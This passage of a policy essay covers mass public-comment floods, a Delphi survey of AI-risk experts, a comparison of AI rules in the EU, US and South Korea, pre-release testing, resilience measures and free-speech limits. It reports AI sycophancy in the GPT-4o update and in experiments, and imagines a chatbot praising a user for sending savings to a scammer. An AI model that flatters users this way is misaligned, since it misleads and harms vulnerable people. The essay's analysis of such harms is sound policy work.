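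The FCC is an obvious target for mass submissions. When it asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A similar flood could have slowed the robocall ruling, which also drew on public comments, but there is no sign that this happened or that machine-written submissions delayed any of the other responses in the table. Such floods also don't require AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many records requests that it had to take staff away from running elections, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount. Mass submissions are a plausible cause of future delays, but there is less evidence for them than for the other five causes.

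Defenses against mass submissions can be unfair. Agencies could use AI to sort the submissions, but software errors would then affect whose views count. Complicated forms or fees for faster handling would favor people with money and lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how the public takes part. People could vote on short statements while software looks for points on which opposing groups agree, or officials could consult randomly selected citizens. Both methods make mass submissions less useful, but online voting still needs a way to check that each participant is a real person.

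### What 272 experts expect

Officials who can't wait for proof often turn to experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

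The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global breakdown of truth and trust. If governments and companies do nothing new, false information has an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest among the risks. The top four scored between 3.47 and 3.49, so the order among the five means very little. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, with an error range of 8.9% to 18.1%. With cost-effective safeguards, the chance fell below 10%.

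The misinformation category covers false information that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation belongs to a separate risk, which also includes surveillance. Misinformation didn't rank in the top five for severity, but 22.1% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' concerns. One reason may be that only experts who knew a risk well rated its severity, while all of them could pick any three concerns. Another possible reason is that the severity scale described ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, damage to property and loss of privacy, but had no column for emotional dependence or weakened judgement. Experts who worried about these effects had to rate them as some other kind of harm.

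Loss of human agency and autonomy was outside the top five on both measures. Like every other risk in the study, it still had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5% with safeguards. Experts disagreed about who should prevent it. One considered users primarily responsible because they decide what to delegate, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without safeguards and 5% with them. Another considered the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible because their design choices determine how much autonomy users keep.

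The panel mostly agreed with the second expert. For nearly all the risks, it rated AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that such a split is normal. In aviation, for example, passengers die in crashes, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. But aviation has binding standards and makes those in charge liable for mistakes, whereas the equivalent rules for AI are new or missing.

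The study is good evidence of what informed people fear and whom they would hold responsible, but much weaker evidence of how likely the harms are. People who work on AI risks may worry about them more than others do, and research on forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% came from North America or Europe. Seeing other people's answers can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make a group agree for bad reasons.

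The reasoning in some of the written comments was loose. One expert justified a high rating for false information by saying that scams already cost Australia around $10 billion a year. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put reported losses in 2024 at about A$2 billion. Unreported losses would narrow the gap, but the total would still include scams that didn't involve AI. Another expert asked whether the ratings should measure all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The study didn't settle this, so its ratings can't be used as evidence that AI amplifies harm.

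Experts' agreement that developers should bear primary responsibility makes it harder for a developer to argue that protecting users is mainly the users' job. But it can't settle who should bear that responsibility, because the question is partly moral.

### The rules in December 2026

Much of the relevant law is less than two years old. The table compares the European Union, the United States and South Korea.

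| Subject | European Union | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are talking to AI | Required since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious | Required for companion chatbots in New York since November 2025 and, where users could be misled, in California since January 2026 | Required since 22 January 2026 |
| Manipulation | Techniques likely to cause significant harm banned since 2 February 2025 | General ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | The main AI law has no equivalent of the European ban |
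| Minors | Harmful exploitation of age banned since 2 February 2025 | California requires break reminders every three hours and safeguards against sexual content | Mainly laws on sexual offences and harmful content |
| Synthetic media | Labels required since 2 August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems | Publishing sexual deepfakes a crime since May 2025; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026 | Labels required since 22 January 2026; possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime since 2024 |

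Several governments have postponed parts of their rules. The European Union's AI Act was due to require hidden, machine-readable marks in AI-generated content from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December. They also agreed to delay most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. But the same agreement added a ban, effective 2 December, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

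California's legislature delayed a law on detecting and marking AI content from January to August 2026. South Korea's AI law took effect on time, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A law's effective date can therefore make a response look faster than it is. The date when companies begin to comply matters more to someone like Margaret.

The rules also leave gaps. Under all three systems, a chatbot can disclose that it is AI and then praise a user for sending their savings to a scammer. The European ban might cover such a reply, but a regulator would have to show both manipulation and likely harm. Disclosure also does little against flattery. In the sycophancy experiments, participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and still trusted the one that agreed with them.

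### Acting before release

One way to shorten the lag is to look for harm before releasing a product. The GPT-4o update is the best argument for this, because OpenAI had the model, the testers and a warning, and a test for sycophancy might have stopped the release. A correction by the developer also protects every user at once, while a warning to users has to reach them one by one. This is why many of the Delphi experts wanted to intervene "upstream".

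Testing before release works best for harms that appear in a single answer. A developer can check in an afternoon whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph, but can't check that quickly how a year of friendly conversation with a chatbot affects someone. Testing also covers only harms that someone has thought of, and regulators would need to decide how much harm is acceptable. They can't use the contagion model's filtering threshold to decide this, because nobody has measured the quantities it depends on.

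Competition is the main reason not to leave this testing to the companies. A developer that delays a release puts itself at a disadvantage, while the benefits go to everyone. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action won't be enough. OpenAI's quick withdrawal is a partial counterexample, but the company acted after the flattery had become embarrassing. When users like a harmful feature, competition gives companies a reason to keep it.

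### Building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Kramer needed $150 and widely available software to make the robocall, so strict testing of the newest models would probably not have stopped him. Better checks on callers' numbers could have stopped the call whether or not the voice was cloned. The same reasoning supports code words within families, delays on unusual bank transfers and prompt fact-checks that chatbots can find. These measures also work against deception that doesn't involve AI, so they are worth having even if AI turns out to add little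 to the harm.

Efforts to build resilience can turn into advice to be careful. People who are grieving, psychotic or 14 years old are the least able to follow such advice, and one of the Delphi experts warned against making the people affected responsible for risks they can't control. This objection applies much more to leaflets and warning labels than to a bank holding a payment for a day. Resilience also takes years to develop, while a company can remove a dangerous feature within days, so the two approaches complement each other more than they compete.

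### Free speech and access

In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws against falsehood, and courts have struck some down. California passed two laws against election deepfakes in 2024, and a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement challenged them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one for violating the right to free speech and the other for conflicting with the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts. A vague ban on misleading media can easily cover satire, and politicians have a strong incentive to call satire of themselves deceptive.

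The Take It Down Act targets a narrower and more serious harm, but civil liberties groups object to its rule that platforms must remove an image within 48 hours. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but very little for deleting a lawful one, so they will tend to delete whatever people complain about. The groups have a point, and a penalty for knowingly false complaints would improve these incentives without making victims wait, which matters because an intimate image can spread widely in two days.

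Requiring a chatbot to identify itself as AI restricts speech much less than regulating which opinions it may express. Rules on sycophancy fall somewhere in between. A law could require developers to test for it and publish the results without prescribing what a chatbot should say to someone who has quarrelled with her brother.

One objection to restrictions is that protecting some users can deprive others of something useful. Age checks may require adults to hand over identity documents before they discuss their health or sexuality. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would also take them away from lonely teenagers who find them helpful. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the same day he signed the law that requires reminders and safeguards. He said he feared the stricter bill would lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

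That compromise keeps the chatbots available but relies on measures that may not work. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think that a reminder every three hours would weaken a strong attachment. From July 2027, companies will have to report to California on how they handle suicidal users, but the law doesn't require them to compare users who get the reminders with users who don't. A legislature that wants to know whether its rule helps could introduce it in stages, so researchers can compare children already covered with those who aren't yet.
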